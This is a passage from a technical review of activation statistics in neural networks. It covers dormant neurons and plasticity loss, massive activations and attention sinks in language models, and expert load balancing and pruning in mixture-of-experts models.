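|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation (penalises large weights) | smaller | kept rising | stopped growing | lower |
| Shrink and Perturb (shrinks weights and adds noise) | almost none | fewer | stopped growing | lower |
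| Dropout (randomly silences neurons) | larger | similar | similar | similar |
| Adam (a common optimiser) | much larger | rose to about 60% | similar | dropped sharply |

Dropout made the loss of plasticity worse without producing more dead neurons, so something else must have caused the extra loss. Shrink and Perturb nearly eliminated the loss despite a lower effective rank, so falling rank can't be the whole explanation either.

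### Cause or symptom?

Dead ReLU neurons stop learning, so a network in which most of a layer has died has fewer neurons that can learn. But this may not be why networks typically lose plasticity (the ability to learn). Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, found that networks often lose plasticity without large numbers of dead neurons.

In one study, researchers trained 128 DQN agents on simple tasks built from image datasets. Every 5,000 steps, they copied the network and gave the copy 2,000 steps to learn random new targets. A higher final loss meant less plasticity. They then compared plasticity with the number of inactive neurons, the size of the weights, the rank of the weights and the rank of the activations. Each of the four correlated positively with plasticity on some tasks and negatively on others, and most of the correlations were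 weak. None of them can therefore be a universal explanation, though inactive neurons could still harm networks that have many of them.

Lyle and colleagues' alternative explanation is a badly conditioned loss surface. The loss surface gives the network's error for every possible setting of its weights. If it is very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, steps small enough for the steep directions make little progress in the flat ones. In their tests, copies of the network taken later in training learned the new targets more slowly and erratically, but did not get stuck at a fixed error. Ordinary training also sharpened the surface much more than random weight changes of the same size. Prakash, He and colleagues also found, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, that networks fail to learn a new task when the loss surface has lost most of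 its useful curvature by the start of that task.

A year later, in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argued that several independent mechanisms can each reduce plasticity. They demonstrated one of these by training networks on fixed targets, which were random numbers plus a constant. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new numbers. This could matter for game-playing agents, whose predicted rewards grow as they improve.

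Lyle and colleagues also studied what happens when the labels suddenly change. At first, training mainly corrects confident wrong answers, and its updates push a neuron's pre-activation up or down on all inputs at once. Many neurons end up always off or always on, though some later recover. This explains the jumps that Sokar and colleagues saw at each shuffle. Dead neurons are therefore a consequence of the sudden change as well as a possible obstacle to later learning. When Lyle and colleagues changed only 1% of the labels at a time, learning hardly suffered.

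The most reliable remedy in their classification tests was combining L2 regularisation with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's pre-activations to have mean 0 and variance 1 for each input. Dohare and colleagues had found that normalisation made the problem worse in the long run, but they used a different kind of normalisation and did not combine it with L2 regularisation.

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.51 between the share of dead neurons and final accuracy across many settings. A linear relationship with the share of dead neurons therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.26). Networks with less than about 8% dead neurons consistently reached 27–33% accuracy, while those with more than 25% reached 20% or less.

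### Neurons that are always on

A ReLU neuron that fires on every input passes on a weighted sum, so it adds no nonlinearity to the network. The dormancy score still counts such a neuron as healthy. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, therefore tracked the firing rate of every neuron. On Dohare's two-object tasks, ReDo removed most of the neurons with firing rates near 0%, but many other neurons settled at rates of 75–95%. Networks trained with ReDo were less accurate than those trained with the other remedies tested.

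Robine and colleagues then controlled the firing rates directly. After each batch, their method adds 0.001 to a neuron's offset if the neuron fired too rarely and subtracts 0.001 if it fired too often. A target firing rate of 50% worked best, which fits the theory that an on/off signal carries the most information when both states are equally common. The method beat continual backpropagation on both the two-object tasks and the growing set of 100 classes.

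This is stronger evidence than ReDo's results that activity matters, because the method leaves the learned weights in place. On the two-object tasks, though, the comparison network already had normalisation and L2 regularisation and was losing little plasticity, so the gain of about 1 percentage point may come from using neurons better in general.

Networks can also learn well with very few live neurons. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied Atari agents whose first layers keep their random initial weights. In Pong, these agents reached expert play with only 3 to 8 of the next layer's 64 neurons alive, although training took far longer than usual. Most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, so the layer's inputs lie far from zero and vary little. All the inputs therefore tend to fall on the same side of a neuron's threshold, which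 leaves the neuron always on or always off.

Subtracting the average screen raised the number of live neurons from 3–6 to 59–63, and learning became at least ten times faster. In Breakout, however, Norton kept more neurons alive by reducing the layer's learning rate, and the agents scored lower. This shows that more live neurons don't always come with better learning, but it is only weak evidence that they don't help, because the lower learning rate may itself have slowed the agents down.

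### Larger networks and transformers

Many newer reinforcement-learning agents use normalisation and residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* that the dormancy score picks out the wrong neurons in such agents. They replaced the activation in the formula with the size of the gradient, which indicates how strongly training pushes the neuron's output to change. In an agent learning to make a simulated dog walk, ReDo missed many neurons with small gradients and reset many with large ones.

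That comparison partly depends on gradients being the right standard, so the agents' scores are better evidence. Resetting neurons with small gradients improved performance on four difficult movement tasks, while ReDo did poorly. In a plain ReLU network the two methods worked about equally well, as expected, because a silent ReLU neuron also receives no gradient.

Robine and colleagues' results with an 18-layer residual network fit this account. After training on the growing set of classes, the network had more dormant neurons with ReDo (62.3%) than without any remedy (50.0%), and its accuracy was lower. The dormancy score was still a useful warning sign here, although using it to choose which neurons to reset backfired. Weight size would have been misleading, because the networks with the most dormant neurons had the smallest weights. L2 regularisation keeps shrinking the weights of a neuron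 that receives no gradient. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), dormancy also rose in large, densely connected agents as their gradients collapsed, while large agents with many connections removed mostly avoided the problem.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) report the most direct test on language models. They trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

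All the models eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese, the larger ones later. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

for a model with P parameters. For a billion parameters this gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, though that is an extrapolation from much smaller models. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when the eight languages were mixed throughout training, so sudden changes of task are not necessary.

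Dormancy did not reliably track this decline. With a threshold of 0.01, more than 95% of the neurons in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106-million-parameter model. But the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity than either of them, and its share of dormant neurons did not rise after the fifth cycle, even though its learning kept getting worse. Average weight size and the behaviour of the attention layers did not track the decline consistently either.

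Even the 95% figure is ambiguous, because the score is relative to the layer's average activation. If 95% of the neurons in a layer each have at most 1% of the average activation, the other 5% account for at least 99% of the total. This can happen because most of the layer has gone quiet or because a few neurons have become extremely active.

*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) reports rising dormancy in two larger models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, during training on people's preferences between answers. It counts a neuron as dormant if its activation hardly varies from token to token. Periodic resets kept the number of dormant neurons lower and improved the models' results. But the paper treats low dormancy as direct evidence of preserved plasticity, a link that results from the 12-million-parameter model call into question. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset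 no neurons, so it is unknown whether reviving the dormant layers in their two larger examples would have restored the ability to learn Vietnamese.

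## Massive activations in language models

Many language models produce a few extreme values on almost every text, and these can distort a relative measure such as the dormancy score. Sun, Chen and colleagues named them "massive activations" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They are single coordinates of the residual stream, not activations of feed-forward neurons.

### Four values in Llama-2-7B

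Given a short sentence, a middle layer of Llama-2-7B outputs about 40,000 numbers. Their median magnitude is 0.2, and the four largest magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Sun and colleagues call a value massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median.

In this model, the massive values are always in dimensions 1415 and 2533, whatever the text. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, so a text without a full stop or line break has only two massive values. In Llama-2-13B they occur only at the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B, where they reach 7,100, they also occur at words such as "and" and "of". It is surprising that single dimensions stand out like this, because the residual stream's coordinates can be rotated freely.

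Massive activations appear suddenly in the output of Llama-2-7B's second layer, hardly change until the last few of its 32 layers, and then shrink.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun and colleagues tested what the values do by changing them at the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the model run as usual. Setting the four values to zero made the perplexity on Wikipedia text overflow to infinity. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, which is no better than guessing. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm.

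They then fixed the massive values at their averages over 100 other texts. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%.

Mean ablation removes a value's variation across inputs, and with it any information the value carries about the input. Since only zeroing did damage, the model depends on the values' usual level and makes almost no use of their variation, so they act as a constant bias. The values also vary little. Over 100 texts, the largest one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 5.5% of the mean.

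The experiment left the massive values on the tokens where they naturally occur, so their location, which marks the start of the text and the first full stop, may still be useful to the model.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated both ablations on many more models. These are some of the perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
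|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean doesn't break any of these models, but setting them to zero breaks some. Neither change matters in OPT-6.7B, so its later layers evidently don't depend on the massive values. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break. Models whose massive activations rise suddenly, stay flat and fall suddenly tended to do worse, with some exceptions. One model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations.

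### How one layer creates the spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. In the attention layers of these models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The first token has none before it, so by their account the early attention layers transform it in the same way whatever text follows. This pushes it towards one particular direction in the residual stream.

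In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first, but they rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks can spike later in a text because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves, much like a first token, which can attend only to itself.

An early feed-forward layer then amplifies the token. In Llama-2-7B this happens in the second layer. If both weighted sums in a SwiGLU unit grow with the input's component along some direction, their product grows with the square of that component. For a spiking dimension k, the layer's output is roughly

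output_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

where x is the normalised input, s is the direction, and λ_k is a very large constant that depends on the weights. A token with ten times as large a component along s gets a hundred times the output. Most tokens have almost no component along s, so the layer leaves them at normal size.

All the spiking dimensions share nearly the same s, which explains why they spike together and in fixed proportions. The values from Llama-2-7B fit this well, since 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 are both about 1.7.

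Later layers normally add values to the spiking dimensions that are hundreds of times smaller than the spike, so it persists in the residual stream. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

### From spikes to attention sinks

Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token's vector. Llama models use RMSNorm, which, apart from a learned scale for each dimension, computes

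x = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here h is the token's vector in the residual stream, ‖h‖ is its length and d is the number of dimensions. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so √d is 64. If the length comes almost entirely from two massive values, normalisation turns the pair 2,622 and 1,547 into 55.1 and 32.5, and the pair 802 and 477 into 55.0 and 32.7. An ordinary value of 0.2 alongside either pair shrinks to less than 0.02. Two different tokens therefore end up with nearly the same vector, in which two entries are large and the rest are close to zero.

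An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token from the token's normalised vector. It scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of the current token's query and the earlier token's key. It then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors.

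A spike token has almost the same key in every text, so training can shape a head's queries to match that key. The token then draws attention regardless of its content, which makes it an attention sink. For example, if a head gives the first token a score of 2 and nine other tokens a score of −2 each, the first token's attention weight is e² / (e² + 9e⁻²), or about 86%.

The sink's value vector is nearly constant too. Sun and colleagues found that the spike tokens contributed almost the same vector to the attention output at every position, which is where the constant bias enters the computation. The sink also lets a head place its attention weights harmlessly when no earlier token is relevant, since the weights must add up to 1.

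### One channel or a direction?

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, argue that a single input channel controls the spike. In Llama-3.2-1B this is channel 894 of the normalised vector that enters the amplifying layer. For the first token of one test sequence, the channel's value was 8.8, and all other channels were below 2 in absolute value. For the other four tokens, channel 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0.

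They then fed the layer random numbers. The output contained massive values when they moved the largest number to channel 894, but not when they moved it to channel 0 or 1742. They found a corresponding channel in each of six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, though in some of them the trigger is a strongly negative value.

This also led Mao and colleagues to reject a step in the earlier explanation. To get the square, Sun, Canziani and colleagues had assumed that SiLU hardly changes its input on spike tokens. The vectors of gate values before and after SiLU should then point in the same direction and have about the same length. In Llama-2-7B, the main basis for the earlier explanation, their cosine similarity was 0.97 and the ratio of their lengths was 0.81. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, these values were only 0.23 and 0.16. Of the six models, only Llama-2-7B came close to satisfying the assumption.

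In Mao and colleagues' version, a large value c in the gating channel pushes each neuron's gate far up or far down. SiLU passes on the high gates almost unchanged and reduces the low ones to nearly zero. The square law still holds, but only the neurons with high gates contribute, each in proportion to c². In Llama-3.2-1B, a single neuron, number 1417, produces nearly all of the spike, and its output vector alone has the spike's shape.

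The claim that one channel controls the sink is harder to accept in full. When Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 on the first token, that token kept about 89% of the next layer's attention for any value above −2.5, including ordinary values such as 0 or 1. Its share dropped to about 46% only when they set the channel to −7.5 or lower. The large positive value therefore can't maintain the sink alone, and the first token's other channels probably help. They also acknowledge that a few models show more diffuse behaviour, and they did not test mixture-of-experts models, where individual experts can produce the spikes.

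In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give normalisation a larger role than Sun, Canziani and colleagues do. In Qwen3-4B the spike appears in layer 7, where the learned scales of the RMSNorm before the feed-forward layer magnify the first token far more than the others. The two accounts differ partly in how they classify these scales. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count them as part of the feed-forward weights, which works because multiplying by a learned scale and then by a weight matrix is the same as multiplying by one adjusted matrix.

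### Spikes without sinks, and sinks without spikes

A more important disagreement is whether sinks need spikes. Shi, Wang and colleagues describe sinks as a consequence of the spike rather than of softmax. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the connection by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if one token in the first half of a 64-token text received, on average, more than 30% of the head's attention.

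| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh, which squashes each value separately, in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention channel, set by the token's current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
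| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

With DynamicTanh, massive activations almost vanish while attention sinks become more common. Training on late positions makes the activations ten times larger and sinks far less common, so neither phenomenon is necessary for the other. A context-dependent gate removes most sinks, which supports the idea that attention heads use sinks to reduce their output when it isn't useful. Gates that don't depend on the context leave most sinks in place.

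Perplexity barely changed in any of these models, but a model can get worse in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. Owen and colleagues trained Llama-style models with a billion parameters and compared their average accuracy on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. DynamicTanh reduced the largest activation from 1,416 to 47 and accuracy from 50.3% to 49.9%. Combining it with a method that limits the spread of the weights brought accuracy back to 50.3%. Separating spikes from sinks seems to do little harm to performance if developers do it from the start of training.

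Another remedy gives each attention head an extra learned key and value to use as a bias in place of a token, but its results are less consistent. Sun and colleagues reported that it eliminated massive activations in GPT-2 without affecting performance. Owen and colleagues also saw the values shrink in GPT-2, but the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, throughout training. The remedy failed in their Llama-style model, where the largest value was 1,512.

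The effect of removing spikes or sinks from a finished model depends on the model. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) set three massive dimensions in Llama-3-8B to fixed values, and the sink disappeared. GPT-2 and Pythia-410M produce sinks in other ways, which fits Owen and colleagues' finding that zeroing the massive values hardly affects GPT-2. Shi, Wang and colleagues may therefore be right about the models they examined, even though a model trained differently can have sinks without spikes.

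In a masking experiment on Qwen3-4B, they set some of the first token's values to zero before each attention layer, from the spike layer onwards. Masking the 10% of dimensions with the largest RMSNorm scales raised average accuracy slightly, from 64.4% to 64.9%, while masking all dimensions lowered it to 37.9%. When they fine-tuned the model with all dimensions masked, accuracy reached 62.2%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from removing values that the model had learned to rely on, and it could largely learn to do without them.

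Massive activations also occur in newer hybrid models, which use ordinary attention in only some layers. The other layers use linear attention, which takes less computation and keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 12 published hybrids with up to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H. They found that the values rise just before an ordinary attention layer and often fall after it. When they trained small models with a single ordinary attention layer at different depths, the massive activations moved with the layer, which is good evidence that their purpose is connected with attention.

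Gates made the spikes in these hybrids much smaller but did not remove them. In six hybrids, deleting the four largest values before each ordinary attention layer reduced average accuracy by between 22% and 64% of its original level.

### What counts as an abnormal value

An alarm for any activation above 1,000 would go off on practically every text Llama-2-7B processes, including those it handles perfectly. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the normal size of the largest activations differs so much between models. In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, training without weight decay, a standard method for keeping weights small, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, while perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.4. Doubling the training data halved the largest activation.

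A monitor could instead compare each value with its usual range at the same layer, dimension and type of token. In Llama-2-7B, a value of 2,600 is normal where the largest activation usually occurs. A value of 20 there would be 18 standard deviations below the mean, but a test for large values alone would miss it. The mean ablation shows that small deviations from the usual value have little effect on the output. Such deviations could still coincide with errors that have another cause, but none of these experiments tested that.

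The comparison also has to use inputs in the same format. Most models expect a special marker at the start of each text. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models with the marker but none without it. In this case, the absence of massive activations was the sign of an unusual input, and the models also predicted text less well without the marker.

Spikes distort other statistics as well. Suppose a dimension has one value of 2,622 and is 0.2 in size on the other 4,095 tokens of a text. Its mean size is 0.84, about four times its size on a typical token. Two dimensions that spike on the same token will have a correlation close to 1 or −1 even if they are unrelated on every other token. In layers after the spike appears, the activation vectors for the first tokens of different texts point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine similarity is almost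 useless for comparing the texts. Extreme dimensions can also leave many features dead in a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream. Leaving out the spike tokens, or analysing them separately, avoids much of this.

An activation's size alone can cause problems when it exceeds the largest value the number format can represent. In Gemma 3, massive activations exceeded the limit of a common 16-bit format, which is about 65,500. The values became infinite and disrupted both ordinary use and fine-tuning, so Owen and colleagues had to run these models in a 32-bit format.

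## Expert load in mixture-of-experts models

The measurements so far describe single numbers, such as a neuron's activation or one coordinate of the residual stream. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, developers can also count how often the model uses each of its experts, which are whole sub-networks. They use these counts during training to spread the work across experts, and sometimes afterwards to decide which experts to delete.

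### How a router assigns tokens

An MoE layer replaces a transformer's usual feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. As Li (2026) explains in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, this lets the number of parameters grow much faster than the computation per token. For example, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per layer for each token.

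The router multiplies the token's vector x by learned weights to get a score s_i for each expert. It keeps the k highest scores, which is called top-k selection, and only those experts run. The layer's output is the weighted sum of their outputs:

y = Σ g_i E_i(x), where g_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

Both sums run over the selected experts. With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, the first two experts run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Some models calculate the weights over all experts before selecting any, and some have extra "shared" experts that run on every token.

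Expert load is the share of tokens that the router sends to an expert. If the router selects k of N experts for each token, the average load is k/N, or 6.25% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Load is an expert's firing rate, and it doesn't need an arbitrary threshold because the router selects experts explicitly. But load counts an expert with a weight of 0.27 the same as one with a weight of 0.73, so some studies average the routing weights instead.

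### Routing collapse

In routing collapse, the router sends nearly all tokens to a few experts. This can start with the random initial weights, which give some experts slightly higher scores and therefore more tokens. An expert learns only from the tokens it processes. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) calculate that an expert selected with probability p gets about Tp updates in T training steps. Over 100,000 steps, that is 10,000 updates for an expert with a 10% chance of selection and 1,000 for one with a 1% chance. The busier expert improves faster, the router learns to prefer it, and the gap widens. A similar feedback loop produced the dead neurons that Dewulf and colleagues traced to the Muon optimiser.

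*Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (Hussamuddin and Fayyaz, 2026) measures a collapse in a small classifier that recognises four emotions from text, speech and motion capture. The classifier has seven experts and no load balancing. Its router gives every expert some weight, but an expert with a small weight also gets a small gradient, so the feedback loop that causes collapse still operates.

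The effective number of experts for a test sample is the exponential of the entropy of its weights. Two equal weights count as 2 experts, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as about 1.4. The average across the test samples was 1.88 out of seven. This low average doesn't prove a collapse, because a router that sent each sample to one well-chosen expert would score 1. The load is clearer evidence, because in the most extreme run two experts were the router's first choice for 99.1% of the samples, and three experts were never the first choice.

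### Feeding the load back into training

The traditional remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra term that training minimises along with the prediction error. He and colleagues give a common version:

L = α Σ f_i P_i

Here f_i is expert i's load divided by the average load, P_i is the average probability that the router gives expert i, and α sets the strength. Suppose there are four experts and k = 1. With perfect balance, every f is 1 and every P is 0.25, so the sum is 1. If one expert gets every token with an average probability of 0.7, its f is 4 and the sum is 2.8. The count f has no gradient, so training reduces the loss through P, mostly by lowering the probabilities of the busiest experts. The drawback is that these gradients compete with those from the prediction error.

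DeepSeek-V3 balances expert load mainly by adding a bias b_i to each expert's score before the top-k selection. After each training step, the bias goes down by a fixed amount γ if the expert was overloaded and up by γ if it was underloaded. Robine and colleagues' method for balancing neurons uses the same rule.

This invented example has three experts, k = 1 and γ = 0.1. For simplicity, the same six tokens appear at every step with the same scores. A balanced load is two tokens per expert.

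| Token | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | A | A | A |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A | A | A |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.1 | A | B | B |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | A | C | C |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A | B | C |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | B | B | B |
| **Biases (A, B, C)** | | | | 0, 0, 0 | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.1, 0, 0.2 |
| **Tokens (A, B, C)** | | | | 5, 1, 0 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 2 |

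In step 1, A is overloaded, so its bias falls while the biases of B and C rise. In step 2, A has exactly two tokens, so its bias stays the same, while B is overloaded and C is underloaded. By step 3, the load is balanced.

The bias affects only which experts are selected. The weight of an expert's output still comes from the original scores, so C processes token 5 with a weight of 0.30, although A would have had 0.37. According to He and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 performs better with this method than models that rely purely on auxiliary losses.

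Token 5 went to three different experts in three steps, although its scores never changed. An even load in a trained model may therefore reflect the balancing method more than any natural division of labour.

### The same experts in every domain

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether sub-networks in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B specialize in subjects such as law or chemistry, as the name "expert" suggests. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, into nine domains and averaged the routing weights for each domain and layer.

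They then compared the top-k experts of each pair of domains using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of eight with seven experts in common have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78. Two random sets of eight out of 64 would share one expert on average and have a similarity of about 0.07. The average similarity was 0.87 in all three models.

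Wang, Xu and colleagues call the core of this overlap a "Standing Committee". To find it, they take the experts that are in the top k for more than 80% of domains and keep those for which no other candidate has both a better average rank and a more stable rank. Committees have two to five members across the layers they list. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts receive 70.5% of the routing weight.

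By default, however, they recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same words whatever the subject, and routing depends heavily on the current token. The overlap may therefore be partly due to these shared endings.

The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (all equal) towards 1, supports this suspicion. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it was 0.95, slightly more than the 0.94 that would result if the same eight experts always shared all the weight equally. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) counted the assignments of all tokens in a different task and got 0.64 for a version of the same model. The two studies used different texts and one measured weights rather than counts, but the gap is large.

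Wang, Xu and colleagues also found that question words such as "which" and "suppose" and function words such as "the" and "in" went to the same committee members across several domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. This is a case study, but it suggests that a shared core and specialised experts can exist in the same layer.

To test whether the committee matters, they blocked its members in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, in one layer at a time, and let the remaining experts take over the routing weight. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12% when the blocked experts were in an early layer, 9% in a middle layer and 3% in a late one. The share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to 36–38%.

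On the questions the model answered, its accuracy was between 5% and 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The blocking seems to have disrupted how the model answers, whether or not it also removed knowledge. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not block random experts for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the committee matters more than other experts.

### Experts linked to a class or domain

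The emotion classifier is an example of class-linked routing. When Hussamuddin and Fayyaz added attention between text, speech and motion capture before the router, the effective number of experts rose from 1.88 to 3.25. In the run they show in detail, three of the four emotions shared one dominant expert before the change, and the four emotions were spread over three experts after it.

Accuracy barely changed, averaging 66.5% before and 67.8% after over six runs of each version. Runs of the same version differed by up to 13 percentage points. The data rule out an improvement of more than about seven points, but not a smaller one. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that the router had learned to separate the emotions, but the experts had not learned to process them differently.

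Pruning, or permanently deleting part of a network, offers better evidence for domain-linked experts. In *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured expert load in Qwen3-30B-A3B on 32 school-level maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They then deleted the least-used half of the experts in every layer. The model scored 87.8% on new GSM8K problems, slightly above its original 86.4%, so the most-used half was evidently enough for school maths. Deleting a random half instead reduced the score to 30.1%.

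With the same choice of experts, the score on MATH500, a harder set of maths problems, fell from 90.0% to 27.4%. If these experts specialise, they specialise in something much narrower than mathematics as a whole.

These results contradict the Standing Committee less than they seem to, because the Jaccard comparison covers only the top six or eight experts per layer, while half of a Qwen3 layer is 64 experts. Domains could share their busiest experts and differ in the rest.

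### Balanced load can hide identical experts

A layer can have balanced load even if its experts are redundant, as when a router picks at random among 64 identical experts. Finding out whether experts compute different things requires comparing their outputs.

Wang, Tao and colleagues ran every expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same sample tokens, including tokens the router would have sent elsewhere. They averaged each expert's output and used two versions of effective rank to calculate how many independent directions these averages contain. They also estimated how many distinct clusters the experts' output distributions form. In every layer, all three measures were at most about 65% of the number of experts, which for Qwen3 means at most about 83 distinct experts out of 128.

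A model with a less even load can also be the better one. In *How to Loop MoE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models that pass each token through the same experts several times. They compared designs with equal parameter counts and computation but different numbers of experts per layer. As the experts per layer increased from 8 to 64, the load became less even and the router's preferences became stronger, measured as the ratio of the first-choice expert's probability to the median expert's. The model with 64 experts per layer still had a lower loss than the one with 8, by 0.007 nats after 20 billion training tokens and 0.012 after 100 billion. (Prediction loss is in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) Both routing measures depend on the number of experts, so this comparison is only a reason not to treat balance as a goal in itself.

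### A causal audit of expert importance

Many pruning methods rank experts by load or a similar statistic and delete those at the bottom. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such statistics predict what happens when an expert is switched off for a single token. They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with five layers from each. They tested four statistics:

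- load
- the size of the expert's output
- the average routing weight when the expert is selected
- the standard deviation of the expert's activations

Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics at five layers in each of three models, for a total of 60 combinations. For each combination, they sampled 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position, they switched off whichever of the router's selected experts had the highest value of the statistic and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then did the same with the selected expert that had the lowest value. If the statistic indicates importance, switching off the highest-ranked expert should worsen the prediction more.

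No statistic passed in any of the 60 combinations. To pass, a result had to meet a significance threshold corrected for multiple tests and agree with a second test that doesn't assume a normal distribution. The average difference was always less than 0.23 standard deviations, and its sign varied from layer to layer.

As a control, they ranked the experts by their routing weight for the token. This ranking predicted the damage in the last layer of OLMoE, with a difference of 0.231 standard deviations, but not in any of the other 14 layers tested. So the method can detect an effect of this size. With 200 positions, though, a difference has to be about 0.22 standard deviations to meet the corrected threshold for the four statistics. The audit therefore rules out strong predictors but could easily have missed weak ones, and Engmann and colleagues don't claim that the effects are exactly zero.

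A further experiment on OLMoE, which helps to explain the result, switched off several of each token's eight selected experts in one layer at a time, starting with those with the highest weights. In the five layers tested between layers 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight raised the loss by an average of at most 0.083 nats. An increase of 0.083 nats is like multiplying the probability of the correct token by 0.92. In the last layer, layer 15, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431, which is like multiplying the probability by 0.65.

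Switching off a single expert also changed the residual stream 41 times as much in layer 15 as in layer 0. If removing almost any expert from an early layer is harmless for the token, no statistic can separate important experts from unimportant ones well there. These figures are averages, though, and don't show what would happen if every layer lost seven experts at once.

### Rarely used experts that the model needs

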